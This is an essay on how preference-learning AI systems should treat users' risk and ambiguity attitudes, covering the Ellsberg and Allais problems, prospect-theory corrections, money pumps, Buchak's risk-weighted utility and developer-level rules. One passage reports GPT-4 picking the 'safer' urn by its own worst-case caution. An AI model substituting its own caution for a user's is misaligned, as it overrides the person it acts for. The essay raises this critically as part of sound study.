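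The researchers also couldn't rule out that people wrongly believed the contents changed between draws. People who avoided the unknown urn also tended to avoid an urn whose contents came from a known lottery (correlation 0.95). The odds for that urn can be calculated, so people may avoid it because they have difficulty combining two stages of chance. An earlier study by Abdellaoui and colleagues found a much weaker link. A learner could still use the known-lottery urn as a check. A user who avoids it as strongly as the unknown one may need help with the calculation, and the learner should offer that help before treating the avoidance as a value.

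### Raiffa's coin

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa argued in 1961 that anyone can remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin. On Ellsberg's three-colour urn, the user would bet on black if the coin lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. If the ball is black or yellow, the coin gives them an even chance of having picked its colour. Their chance of winning is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, whatever the mix of black and yellow, the same as if they bet on red. If black and yellow both pay $101 and red pays $100, the coin-toss bet is better than the bet on red, even for someone who insists on known odds.

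Saito gives three replies to Raiffa. First, Raiffa's argument requires that the user be free to bet on either black or yellow, but Ellsberg's first choice offers only red or black. Second, it requires that the user stick to the result of the toss. A cautious person who gets heads has a bet on black at unknown odds, and may want to toss again or switch to red. The third and deepest disagreement is over how to evaluate the toss. Raiffa considers each possible ball and finds that, if it is black or yellow, the coin gives an even chance of matching it. Someone who considers each side of the coin finds that both heads and tails lead to an ambiguous bet. Saito regards both views as legitimate, and thinks the second makes more sense if the user imagines the ball being drawn after the toss.

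An AI system could deal with some of these replies by offering both colours, tossing the coin after the draw and placing the bet without letting the user reconsider. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) tested a similar arrangement in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*. People could bet on white from an urn with 49 white and 51 red balls, or on green or yellow from an urn of 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportion. Some could also choose a coin bet, in which a third party would toss a coin after the draw and bet on green or yellow accordingly. The coin bet has a 50% chance of winning and white has a 49% chance, so choosing white when the coin bet is available is inconsistent with standard theories of ambiguity aversion.

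Before making their single choice, some people watched a video that gave Raiffa's argument, a video that evaluated the toss from each side of the coin, or both. The table shows how many people in each group of 44 to 60 bet on white.

| Videos | Without the coin bet | With the coin bet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% |
| Raiffa's argument | 27% | 29% |
| The opposing view | not tested | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% |

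Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that ambiguity aversion appeals to more people on reflection than expected utility does. After both videos, the share of people choosing white rose from 45% to 58% when theories of ambiguity aversion allow that choice, and fell from 37% to 23% when they don't. But the rise could be chance, and the fall is only borderline statistically significant. Among people who watched videos, 17% of those not offered the coin bet said their preferences had become less clear, compared with 3% of those offered it.

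The difference between 27% and 58% is the clearest result for a preference learner. When the coin bet was unavailable, most people who saw only Raiffa's argument bet on an unknown colour, while most who saw both views bet on white. A learner that showed its user only Raiffa's argument could easily conclude that ambiguity aversion is an error. It would have a better case for correcting someone who bets on white when the coin bet is available, because that choice gives up a percentage point without avoiding any ambiguity, as the standard theories define it.

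### Whether people keep their choices on reflection

Ellsberg reported that most people he asked did not regard their choices on the urn as mistakes, even after comparing them with the axioms. Raiffa felt guilty about breaking the axioms and analysed the problem further, while others kept their choices cheerfully. Savage also kept his choices on Ellsberg's problems, although he had corrected his answers to Allais. These were informal conversations, many of them with experts, and Ellsberg called for controlled experiments. Slovic and Tversky included an Ellsberg problem in their 1974 study, and violations again persisted after people had read the arguments.

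However, some people in laboratory experiments violate the theory without having thought their choices through. Esponda and Vespa roughly halved violations on the urn by asking a contingent question. A learner should ask the same question before it treats someone's first choices as a sign of what they value.

### When the system knows more than the user

Suppose the system has records of thousands of draws from the urn, which show that 33 balls are black. The user knows only that the number is between 0 and 60, and asks the system to bet on red or black for $100. Only the user now faces ambiguity, so the system must act either on its own probabilities or on the user's caution.

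The worst-case rule applies a person's caution to the range that the evidence leaves open. The system's evidence narrows that range to a single number, 33, which is more than 30, so black is the better bet under the rule. Even a user who values known odds would therefore have reason to bet on black if they had the system's evidence and trusted it. If the system bet on red to match what the user would do alone, it would copy their ignorance as well as their caution.

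The user's caution still matters when the system is unsure. Suppose its best guess is 33 black balls, but anything from 28 to 38 is plausible. If the user's ρ is 1/4, black is worth 0.25 × 33 + 0.75 × 28 = 29.25 balls, less than red's 30, so the system should bet on red. If it can narrow the range to 31–35, it should bet on black however cautious the user is. To find ρ, the system would need more than bets on one urn. It could ask about several urns with different stated limits, and ask separately which contents the user considers plausible.

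A good objection is that the user may be unable to check the system's records. Ellsberg's definition of ambiguity covers unreliable and conflicting information as well as missing information, so a confident report from an unfamiliar adviser may replace one unknown with another. The system should widen its range to allow for its own mistakes and, if it can, show the user its evidence before betting. It should not add caution of its own. GPT-4 (2023) chose red on the urn and called it the safer option because the alternative might have no chance of winning. This reasoning follows the worst-case rule, which a system acting for someone else should apply only as far as that person would.

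Showing the user the evidence may not change their choices. Ellsberg found that people became somewhat less reluctant to bet on an unknown urn after seeing a small sample from it. But *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle* reports an experiment in which reducing ambiguity this way did not reduce violations of Savage's theory. That result fits prospect theory, which allows violations even when people know the odds. If a user still makes inconsistent bets after finding out what is in the urn, the learner should stop attributing them to ambiguity and consider how the user treats known risks.

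## Correcting choices to fit expected utility

Health researchers have been correcting people's choices between known risks since the 1990s. To compare treatments, they need a number for how good it is to live with an illness, and they often get it from the standard gamble. A person imagines choosing between living in a health state for certain and taking a gamble that gives full health with probability p and death otherwise. The researcher changes p until the person finds the two options equally good. If full health has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0, the gamble's expected utility is p, so researchers have taken p as the utility of the health state.

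That last step assumes that people follow expected utility theory when they answer. Wakker and Stiggelbout warned in *Explaining Distortions in Utility Elicitation through the Rank-dependent Model for Risky Choices* (1995) that they don't, and that the standard gamble therefore makes people look too cautious and poor health look too good. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed numerical corrections based on prospect theory in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory* (2001).

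A preference learner could follow the same procedure. It would fit prospect theory to the user's choices, discard the probability weighting and loss aversion as errors, and keep the utilities. It would then recommend the option with the highest expected utility, calculated with the true probabilities.

### From an answer of 85% to a utility of 0.65

Suppose a patient finds a health state as good as an 85% chance of full health. Without a correction, its utility is 0.85. Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function, with their value of 0.61 for gains, gives

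w(0.85) = 0.85^0.61 / (0.85^0.61 + 0.15^0.61)^(1/0.61) ≈ 0.906 / 1.385 ≈ 0.65.

On this account, the 85% chance counts for only 0.65 in the patient's decision, so the health state they consider equally good has a utility of 0.65.

A difference of that size can change a treatment decision. In *Speech and survival* (1981), a study of cancer of the larynx, about 60% of patients survived for three years after surgery but lost their normal speech. Radiation preserved normal or nearly normal speech, but only 30% to 40% survived. If we measure survival only at three years and assume 40% survive with radiation, surgery is better when life without normal speech has a utility above 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. A patient who gave the 85% answer about losing their speech would get surgery without the correction (0.51 against 0.40) and radiation with it (0.39 against 0.40). If only 30% survived with radiation,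 surgery would be better either way.

The calculation so far leaves out loss aversion. Van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004), in *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*, give formulas that depend on what the person compares the outcomes with. Someone who takes the illness as their starting point sees full health as a gain and death as a loss. If U is the utility of the illness, the gain is worth 1 − U and the loss is worth U. The person is indifferent when

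w⁺(p) × (1 − U) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × U,

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses, and λ is how much more a loss matters than a gain of the same size. Solving for U gives

U = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)).

With Tversky and Kahneman's values (λ of 2.25, and 0.69 in the weighting function for losses), the 85% answer gives a utility of 0.57. For someone who takes full health as the starting point, illness and death are both losses, so the utility is 1 − w⁻(0.15), or 0.78.

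| Starting point | Utility of the illness | Value of surgery | Value of radiation | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.40 | Surgery |
| Full health | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.40 | Surgery |
| Death | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.40 | Radiation |
| The illness | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Radiation |

The same answer can therefore support either treatment, depending on a starting point that the researcher can't observe. Van Osch and colleagues favour the illness as the starting point, because it stays the same while the researcher varies the gamble, and because their instructions asked people to imagine it as their current state.

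In this example, a system that treated the weights as part of what the patient wants would also recommend radiation. Using a utility of 0.65 for the illness, it would value surgery at w(0.60) × 0.65, or 0.31, and radiation at w(0.40), or 0.37. So a designer can see a problem with the uncorrected 0.85 without believing that expected utility is the right standard. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) take a similar position in *QALYs without bias?*. They correct health utilities for loss aversion and probability weighting but decline to call either irrational.

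### Correcting the Allais choices

To correct the choices of 1A and 2B, the learner needs at least one more answer from the user. It could ask what chance of $5 million would be as good as a certain $1 million. If the user answers 92%, a learner that assumes expected utility will set u($5m) at 1/0.92, or about 1.09, on the scale where $1 million is worth 1. This is below 1.1, so the learner will recommend 1A and 2A, as Savage did.

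A learner that corrects for probability weighting will set u($5m) at 1/w(0.92), or 1.35. With the weights, the fitted model values 1B at 0.98, against 1 for 1A, and 2B at 0.25, against 0.20 for 2A, so it reproduces both of the user's choices. Once the learner removes the weights, 1B has an expected utility of 1.025, against 1 for 1A, and 2B has 0.135, against 0.11 for 2A. The learner therefore recommends 1B and 2B, the opposite of Savage's correction.

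The procedure therefore determines which choice to change, provided the model fits and the utility left after removing the weights is what the user values. The figures above use an average weighting function, which is risky when advising one person. If a patient's parameter is 0.8 rather than 0.61, their 85% answer gives a utility of 0.78 rather than 0.65, and surgery becomes the better treatment again.

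### Evidence for the corrected utilities

Researchers can't directly observe anyone's true utility for an illness, so they check whether different methods of measuring it agree. Bleichrodt and colleagues compared the standard gamble's general form with a method that fixes the probabilities and varies the certain outcome. If people followed expected utility theory, the two methods would give the same utilities, but they agreed only after the researchers applied their corrections.

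Van Osch and colleagues compared the standard gamble with the time trade-off, which involves no probabilities. In the time trade-off, people say how many years of healthy life would be as good as their remaining life expectancy with the illness. The researchers analysed answers from 43 healthy people about six states of rheumatoid arthritis. The uncorrected standard gamble gave higher utilities than the time trade-off. The correction that treats everything as a gain brought the two methods' utilities closest together. The correction that takes the illness as the starting point gave lower utilities than the time trade-off.

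Yet van Osch and colleagues prefer the latter correction. They think the time trade-off also gives figures that are too high, because people dislike losing years of life and pay too much attention to the number of years. They may be right, but they are choosing a correction based on a theory about which errors people make, even though the comparison favors the other correction.

Lipman and colleagues measured weighting and loss aversion separately for each of 99 students and corrected both methods. The correction removed the statistically significant differences between the methods for all three health states. Measuring each person separately is clearly better for a preference learner, because people vary widely. The researchers still called for further validation of the corrected figures, and two methods could agree but share an error.

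### Money pumps

The system needs a reason beyond better measurement to base its advice on expected utility. The best-known reason is that someone who violates the independence axiom can lose money through a "money pump", a series of trades that each look attractive to them.

A trader could try one on the user from the risk-attitude reading, who squares probabilities and values $5 million at 2. The user holds option 1B, set out as Savage's 100 tickets, and each trade costs $1,000.

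1. Before the draw, the trader offers to exchange 1B for 1A. The user values 1A at 1 and 1B at 0.9901, and pays, assuming that $1,000 matters less to them than the difference.
2. Someone draws a ticket and tells the user only whether it is one of tickets 1 to 11. If it isn't, the user receives $1 million, which 1B would also have paid, and has wasted the fee.
3. If it is one of tickets 1 to 11, the user is about to receive $1 million. The trader offers to exchange it for the gamble G, which has a 10/11 chance of paying $5 million. The user values G at (10/11)² × 2, or 1.65, and pays again.

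After the final trade, the user has what they would have had under 1B, minus $2,000. They would have been better off refusing every trade, whichever ticket came up. Someone who shows the Allais pattern but prefers $1 million to G would avoid this pump. The trader could instead start them on 2A, sell them 2B before the draw, and sell them the $1 million back afterwards.

The pump works on people who consider each trade by itself. A more far-sighted user would foresee exchanging the $1 million for G and refuse to pay for 1A. But far-sighted users can lose money too. Suppose this user has 1A, with a free option to switch to G if one of tickets 1 to 11 is drawn. They expect to use the option, which would turn 1A into 1B, so they would pay the trader to remove it, even though they could keep 1A for free by ignoring the option.

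Users can avoid both losses by choosing the best overall plan at the start and keeping to it, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice. A resolute user keeps 1A and turns down G after the draw. Critics object that the user then acts against their own preference at the moment of choice, since G by itself is worth 1.65 to the user and the million only 1. A defender can answer that the user preferred the whole plan, and that the draw revealed nothing the user hadn't allowed for. Resolute choice is attractive for a preference learner because the system can carry out the plan for the user, refusing the later trade without changing either 1A or 2B.

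Few people ever meet such a trader, who would need to know their preferences precisely and interrupt a lottery at the right moment. For this user, replacing 2B with 2A is as bad as losing a 3.1-percentage-point chance of $1 million, and the correction would impose that loss even if no trader ever appeared. Software that trades for people might meet exploitative offers more often, but it could check each sequence of trades and decline any that guarantees a loss. The money pump is a much better reason to add this check than to correct choices that nobody is exploiting.

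Another argument for correction is that people accept the independence axiom when they see it stated as a general rule, as most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants did. But many of those participants kept choices that broke it, and people who accept a rule in general haven't necessarily agreed to let someone else enforce it when one of their options is a guaranteed million.

### Yudkowsky's version of the problem

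Yudkowsky's *The Allais Paradox* (2008) uses smaller prizes and a simpler structure. A person chooses between a certain $24,000 and a 33/34 chance of $27,000, then between a 34% chance of $24,000 and a 33% chance of $27,000. Since 34% of 33/34 is 33%, each option in the second pair is a 34% chance of getting the matching option in the first.

Yudkowsky's argument uses a switch that determines which prize the person is playing for. While they have only a 34% chance of playing, they prefer the gamble on $27,000, so they pay a penny to switch to it. If a die roll then lets them play, they prefer the certain $24,000 and pay another penny to switch back. Yudkowsky takes the lost pennies to show what is wrong with choosing the certain prize in one pair and the gamble in the other. To collect the pennies, a trader needs to know only the person's two original answers, whereas in Allais's version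 the trader also needs to know whether the person prefers $1 million or G.

Resolute choice is a possible reply here too. The argument also shows less about Allais's own problem, because Yudkowsky's version is a common ratio problem. Someone who squares probabilities makes the same choice in both of Yudkowsky's pairs, since comparing (33/34)² × u($27,000) with u($24,000) gives the same result as comparing 0.33² × u($27,000) with 0.34² × u($24,000). So the user who chose 1A and 2B in Allais's problem because they square probabilities would lose nothing to Yudkowsky's trader. Even if Yudkowsky is right about his own problem, his argument doesn't show that this user made a mistake.

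Some people might defend the choices as consistent with expected utility. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $24,000 may feel worse than winning nothing in a lottery the user would probably have lost anyway. If these count as different outcomes, the choices don't violate independence and the learner has nothing to correct. But a learner that accepted every such description could explain away any violation, so it should look for evidence of disappointment. For example, it could ask the user to make the same choices for a charity, without ever finding out the result. If the pattern remained, disappointment couldn't explain it.

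### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the idea of recovering someone's true preferences by removing their errors, which they call preference purification, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman. They argue that this approach treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In this picture, the shell produces effects such as loss aversion, while the agent inside has the consistent preferences that economists want to satisfy. Psychologists can explain how the shell works, but the economists who use this picture offer no psychology of the inner agent and assume that it is rational.

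Infante and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug wanted $7.12 to sell it. They agree that the wording gives no good reason for such a difference, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. They make the same point about Savage's version of the Allais problem, where expected utility theory doesn't favour either consistent pair of choices over the other.

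The mug example also shows a weakness in using agreement between methods as evidence for a correction. Dividing the selling price by 2.25, Tversky and Kahneman's figure for loss aversion, gives $3.16, almost exactly the other group's price of $3.12. But multiplying the other group's price by 2.25 would make the two groups agree nearly as well, at about $7. Choosing the first correction over the second requires assuming that the extra weight on losses is the error. Researchers who correct for a patient's reluctance to risk death likewise have to assume that the reluctance is an error.

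Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy suppliers sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, people often fail to pick the cheapest, and we can reasonably assume they would rather pay less. An adviser can rank the tariffs by price without knowing anything else about the customer, but no such ranking exists for 1A and 1B.

In a 2016 reply, Hausman separated the criticism into claims that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about what they are, and that policy should make choosing easier instead of satisfying them. He questioned all three and distinguished his own account of welfare from that of the behavioural economists being criticised. Infante and colleagues note that he supports purification as a way to measure welfare but has serious reservations about using it to steer people's choices. A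 designer could follow him by having the learner estimate the user's corrected preferences without assuming that it may act on them.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends the idea behind purification without assuming an inner agent. He relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how the person reasons. On this approach, one can correct someone's choices to make their preferences coherent without assuming that a hidden reasoner already has the answer.

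This answers the psychological objection better than it answers the problem of the mug. If the user has only a vague idea of how much better $5 million would be, a u($5m) of either 1.05 or 1.35 may fit their attitudes. The coherent choices are 1A and 2A at the first value and 1B and 2B at the second. Until the user settles on a value, there may be no fact about which correction serves them.

### Correcting without the user's agreement

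Bernheim and colleagues give criteria for identifying choices that could be improved, and these criteria do not require an inner agent with consistent preferences. They say a decision can go wrong if the person misunderstands the options, has the wrong objective, or fails to pick the best option for their objective. Because they doubt that evidence could ever show that an objective is wrong, they would look only for the other two mistakes.

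Their example is the claim that people who drink a lot of sugary drinks give too little weight to health. A critic can show that the drinkers overlook or underestimate the health risks, but these are misunderstandings. If someone knows all the consequences and still prefers the drinks, further facts can't show that their judgement is wrong. Likewise, a learner can show that the user misread the 1% chance of winning nothing in 1B. If the user understood it, the claim that they gave it too much weight is a claim about their objective.

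A misunderstanding does not by itself justify a correction either, since someone who misunderstands a problem may still pick the right option. In this framework, a failed test only means that the choice no longer counts as evidence of what the person values.

The three tests that Bernheim and colleagues compared also give conflicting results for the common ratio effect. The comparison with riskless choices indicates that the effect comes from error, but people's descriptions of the lotteries do not. The confidence ratings cast doubt on the choices that do not show the effect. A learner that corrected choices automatically could therefore change either the choices that show the effect or those that do not, depending on which test its designer picked.

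The case for acting without the user's agreement is stronger when the user has stated the objective. If they ask for the cheapest tariff and pick a more expensive one by mistake, the system can compare the prices and rely on the instruction to correct the choice. A user who chooses 1A and 2B has not asked the system to maximise expected utility, so someone else would have to supply that standard.

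Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed their correction for cases where interactive sessions to remove the biases are not possible. Such sessions can be impossible when a health service sets one table of utilities for a whole population, or when a patient can no longer answer questions. But a preference learner in conversation with its user can usually hold one. It can show the user that correcting for probability weighting would change 1A to 1B, explain the assumption behind the change, and ask whether they want it.

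## Keeping risk attitudes in the learned target

If a user says they don't want their choices corrected, the learner needs a target that preserves their attitude to risk. It can estimate separately how much the user values each outcome and how they weigh risk, then choose the best option given both. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory gives a formula for combining the two estimates.

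### A utility function and a risk function

Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, values a gamble by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement. Label the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is then

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂) × (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + r(Pₙ) × (u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)).

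Each difference in utility is the gain from moving up one step. The risk function r turns the probability of getting at least that far into a weight. It never decreases, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, rising slowly at first and steeply near certainty, possible gains count for less and the person is cautious.

With r(p) = p² and u($5m) = 2, the formula gives the same values as before, 1 for 1A against 0.9901 for 1B, and 0.0121 for 2A against 0.02 for 2B. The learner picks 1A and 2B, as the user did. Squaring amounts to valuing a lottery by what the person would get on average if they ran it twice and had to keep the worse result.

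The pattern arises because a percentage point of probability adds more weight near certainty. With squared probabilities, raising the chance of at least $1 million from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to the weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021. Buchak shows that her theory allows the Allais pattern only if the first increase adds more weight than the second. With squared probabilities, the pattern appears whenever u($5m) is between 1.21 and 2.99.

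Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, rewrites the formula so that the weights attach to the outcomes themselves. In 1B, $5 million gets a weight of 0.01, $1 million gets 0.9701 and nothing gets 0.0199, so the 1% chance of nothing counts for about 2%. He also extends the theory to people who give the worst outcome infinite weight. Someone who looked only at the worst outcome would be indifferent between an 11% and a 12% chance of $1 million, since both can pay nothing. Under Easwaran's rule, the worst outcome still takes priority, but a person who follows the rule prefers the 12% chance.

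Buchak proves that preferences that satisfy her axioms determine both the utilities, up to scale, and the risk function. But the learner has to ask the right questions to find them. If it asks only about gambles that pay one prize or nothing, it can't distinguish our user from someone who follows expected utility and values $5 million at √2. The two make the same choices because p² × 2 and p × √2 rank such gambles identically. Option 1B distinguishes them because it has three possible outcomes. The expected utility maximiser values it at about 1.03 and takes it, while our user turns it down.

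### Why the risk function might be worth serving

Expected utility theory lets people decide for themselves how good each outcome is and how likely they think it is, but allows only one way of combining the two. Buchak argues that people who can reach only some of their aims must also decide whether to secure a moderate success or keep open the chance of a great one. Two people who want money equally and agree on the odds can decide this differently, and she sees no reason why only one answer should be rational.

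Buchak says that the risk function measures how someone structures the pursuit of their aims. On her view it is neither a belief nor a desire, not even a desire for less risk, so it would be slightly wrong to call it one of the person's ends. Briggs (2015), reviewing her book *Risk and Rationality*, notes that she offers her theory as a rival account of ideal rationality. Prospect theory, by contrast, uses a similar formula to describe what people do, including their mistakes.

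Buchak illustrates the difference with two people who both prefer $50 to a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory can only explain Bob's choice the way it explains Alice's, by assuming that money matters less to him the more he has.

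That conclusion leads to bad predictions at higher stakes. Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. If someone who follows expected utility would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 however rich they were, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. Hardly anyone is that cautious, and if Bob squares probabilities, he refuses the first bet but accepts the second once the gain exceeds $3,000. A learner with no risk function that learns from a user's refusals of small bets could therefore reject excellent large ones on the user's behalf.

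This supports including a risk function in the human model, but Bob's squared weights could still be a distortion he would be glad to lose. Buchak argues that a rational person can weigh risks as Bob does, which removes one reason to assume that his weights are a distortion.

### Sequences of choices and disappointment

One objection is that, over time, a trader can sell such a person a series of losing trades, although a system that commits to a whole plan can refuse them. A subtler problem arises even without a trader. Suppose Bob can take $100 for certain or a gamble with an even chance of $300 or nothing. The gamble is worth $75 to him, so he takes the $100. But if he faces three such choices with independent coins and considers them together, three gambles are worth about $309 to him and three certain payments are worth $300, so he should gamble every time. A system that manages his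 money for years has to decide whether to evaluate his choices separately or together, and his risk function doesn't determine which.

Defenders of expected utility can also explain the Allais pattern by including disappointment in the description of the outcomes, which might work for Yudkowsky's version of the problem. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), a post about this strategy, gives a reason to want such an explanation: when someone departs from expected utility, their preferences no longer match their own estimates of what each option is worth.

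The explanation requires our user to feel very strong disappointment. Suppose the disappointment lowers the utility of winning nothing in 1B from 0 to −d. Option 1B is then worth 1.09 − 0.01d, which is below 1 only if d is more than 9, meaning the disappointment is over nine times as bad as winning $1 million is good. For someone who values $5 million at only 1.2, d would only have to be more than 1, which is much easier to believe. Either way, the objection is mainly to Buchak's account of the choices, and it gives the learner no reason to change them.

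### Risk attitudes in AI agents

The question becomes practical when an AI system books flights or invests savings without asking its user about each step. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), an OpenAI-funded report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compares two designs. A proxy agent represents its user and copies their attitude to risk. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets or tightly limits the risk attitude, and users choose from a menu, much as savers choose between a conservative and an aggressive pension fund.

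Whether an AI system should keep people's risk attitudes in its learned target depends partly on why those attitudes matter. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious person whose financial adviser secretly bets their retirement savings and wins. They suggest that if caution is only a strategy for getting money, the client has lost nothing, and an AI agent could likewise use a different strategy that works. If the client also cares about not being exposed to the risk, the adviser has wronged them whatever the result.

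Buchak is cited for the first view, but her theory gives less support to replacing a user's strategy than this suggests. The adviser looks harmless because we already know the bet paid off. Before the outcome was known, how well the bet served the client's aims depended on how the client weighed risk. On Buchak's account, the adviser's strategy was not better by any neutral standard.

Clatterbuck and colleagues nevertheless lean towards off-the-shelf tools, partly because individual risk attitudes are hard to measure. Another reason is that developers may be responsible for the harm that reckless users cause through their agents. A common test of risk attitudes, which Charles Holt and Susan Laury used in 2002, has ten choices between a safer lottery paying $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one paying $3.85 or $0.10. In both lotteries, the chance of the larger prize rises from 10% in the first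 choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cares only about average winnings takes the safer lottery four times and then switches, while a cautious person switches later.

When Holt and Laury paid out real winnings, people were more cautious than when the choices were imaginary. Raising the stakes made them more cautious still, but only if the money was real. A system that questions its user before it starts work will normally ask about imaginary choices, so it may underestimate the user's caution about large sums. It may also overestimate how often the user breaks the independence axiom, since the Allais pattern is more common with imaginary prizes.

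Different tests of risk attitudes also give different results. People are much more cautious when selling lotteries than when buying them. In a 2014 review, Holt and Laury found that even the ranking of people from most to least cautious changed with the method. This is a more serious problem for a learner than if one method made everyone look more cautious.

A simpler question seems to work better. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked roughly 22,000 Germans how willing they were to take risks in general, and the answers predicted behaviour in experiments with real payoffs. Attitudes to risk in different parts of life, such as driving and finance, correlated at about 0.5, so a general answer is informative but leaves a lot out.

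Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore propose asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and sorting the users into five classes. An agent would get users in the most cautious class to the airport six hours before an international flight, those in the middle class three hours before, and those in the boldest class one hour before. The agent could then adjust to what the user does and says, but only within one domain, so that someone who likes tight connections doesn't end up with riskier investments. They prefer broad classes because a detailed profile fitted to unreliable answers will reproduce the noise in them and predict new choices badly.

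This is a sensible way to choose flights, but it preserves only part of what Buchak wants to keep. Alice and Bob might both rate themselves 3 out of 10, although one cares little about extra money and the other cares about certainty. A user who wants 1A and 2A could end up in the same class as one who wants 1A and 2B. The developer would still have to choose a formula for each class, and that formula would determine which option the agent picks in pair 2. Clatterbuck and colleagues haven't tested the proposal, and they say some users might be happier with an agent whose attitude to risk differs from their own.

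### Acting for one user or for thousands

So far the system has acted for one person, but a developer who writes the rule for an AI agent decides many cases at once. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whom the agent acts for. The agent may act for its user, or for a developer, regulator or someone else who controls many such agents.

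Thoma gives the example of an automated rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Many human coordinators would choose the first, and Thoma considers this neither irrational nor immoral. But always choosing the first looks unreasonable if a developer is setting the rule for 100 independent cases like this. That rule saves 100 people, while always choosing the second accident saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

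The same thing happens in pair 1. Suppose 1,000 users all square probabilities, value $1 million at 1 and $5 million at 2, and each face a separate draw. A system acting for any one of them should take 1A. If the developer adds up utility across users, 1A for everyone totals 1,000. 1B for everyone totals 1,090 on average, because about 100 users get $5 million and about 10 get nothing, and this total will almost certainly not fall below 1,000.

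| Standpoint | 1A | 1B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, squared probabilities | 1 | 0.9901 | 1A |
| Developer, 1,000 separate draws, average total | 1,000 | 1,090 | 1B |
| Developer, 1,000 separate draws, squared probabilities | 1,000 | about 1,084 | 1B |
| Developer, one draw for all 1,000, squared probabilities | 1,000 | 990 | 1A |

The third row shows that the developer doesn't need to be bolder than the users to favour 1B. A developer who also squares probabilities favours it when applying that caution to the total instead of to each person. Three users with separate draws are enough to reverse the choice.

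In pair 2, both standpoints favour 2B, so the developer chooses 1B and 2B. A learner that removed the users' risk weights as a distortion would make the same choices, but the developer does so without claiming that anyone made a mistake. Thoma similarly argues that AI designers usually build agents to maximise the average of some measure of success, which makes sense for someone deciding many cases but may not suit a single user.

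The argument depends on the draws being independent, as the last row shows. If one ticket decides the result for everyone, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 users get nothing, and a cautious developer should take 1A. A trading agent could be in this position if it made the same bet for all its users in the same market.

Counting lives also differs from adding up other people's winnings. The rescue centre serves everyone who might have an accident, and nobody knows in advance which accident they will be in. In pair 1, the 10 users who get nothing receive no share of the 100 large prizes. Each user still faces a 1% chance of nothing, however many others are playing. Thoma acknowledges that a cautious user would have no reason to endorse the developer's rule, because combining the cases doesn't change the outcomes or the odds in the user's own case. If the users agreed beforehand to pool their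 winnings, the developer's calculation would be much more persuasive.

Other cases are easier because users gain from a common rule. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) points out that someone setting the rule for all self-driving cars can look for the driving styles that are safest together, while someone setting it for one car has to take the other cars as given. A driver may accept less control because the common rule makes the road safer for them too. Thoma's rescue cases and the Allais lotteries offer no such benefit, so the two standpoints conflict there.

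### Whose choice it is

Economists who reject paternalism generally want to judge a person's welfare by that person's own preferences, even when those preferences violate expected utility theory. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite Glenn Harrison and Don Ross, who wrote in 2017 that worries about paternalism were the main reason for this view. A preference learner that followed this view would leave the choices of 1A and 2B alone unless the user asked for a change.

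Thoma adds that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was rightly theirs to make. A choice about the user's own lottery clearly is theirs. It is less obvious that the owner of a self-driving car should decide whether it accepts a small risk of killing two strangers to avoid a larger risk of killing one, since the strangers bear the risk.

Thoma thinks liberal neutrality gives a stronger argument for individual control. On this ideal, companies and governments should not impose one answer where reasonable people disagree, so users could have personal risk settings. For cases where a developer doesn't know the user's attitude, she mentions Buchak's proposal to adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In pair 1, that means taking 1A for a stranger. A stranger who would have preferred 1B gives up some expected gain, but never ends up with nothing when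 they could have had a certain million.

Individual settings may make worse overall results almost certain. In Thoma's driving example, the cautious choice carries a 0.3% chance of killing one person and the alternative a 0.1% chance of killing two. Over 100,000 such cases, cars that follow their owners' caution would kill about 300 people instead of about 200. Sharing responsibility between users and developers doesn't remove the conflict, because someone still has to decide which standpoint the design takes, and the party whose standpoint is rejected may be blamed for results they would not have chosen.

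Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards that the people affected have agreed on for the system's role, instead of trying to match anyone's preferences as such. Those standards could require a rescue centre's system to save as many people as possible on average, and a personal financial assistant to respect its client's caution. The assistant would then treat pair 1 as a choice for one client, and the number of other clients would not be a reason to take 1B.

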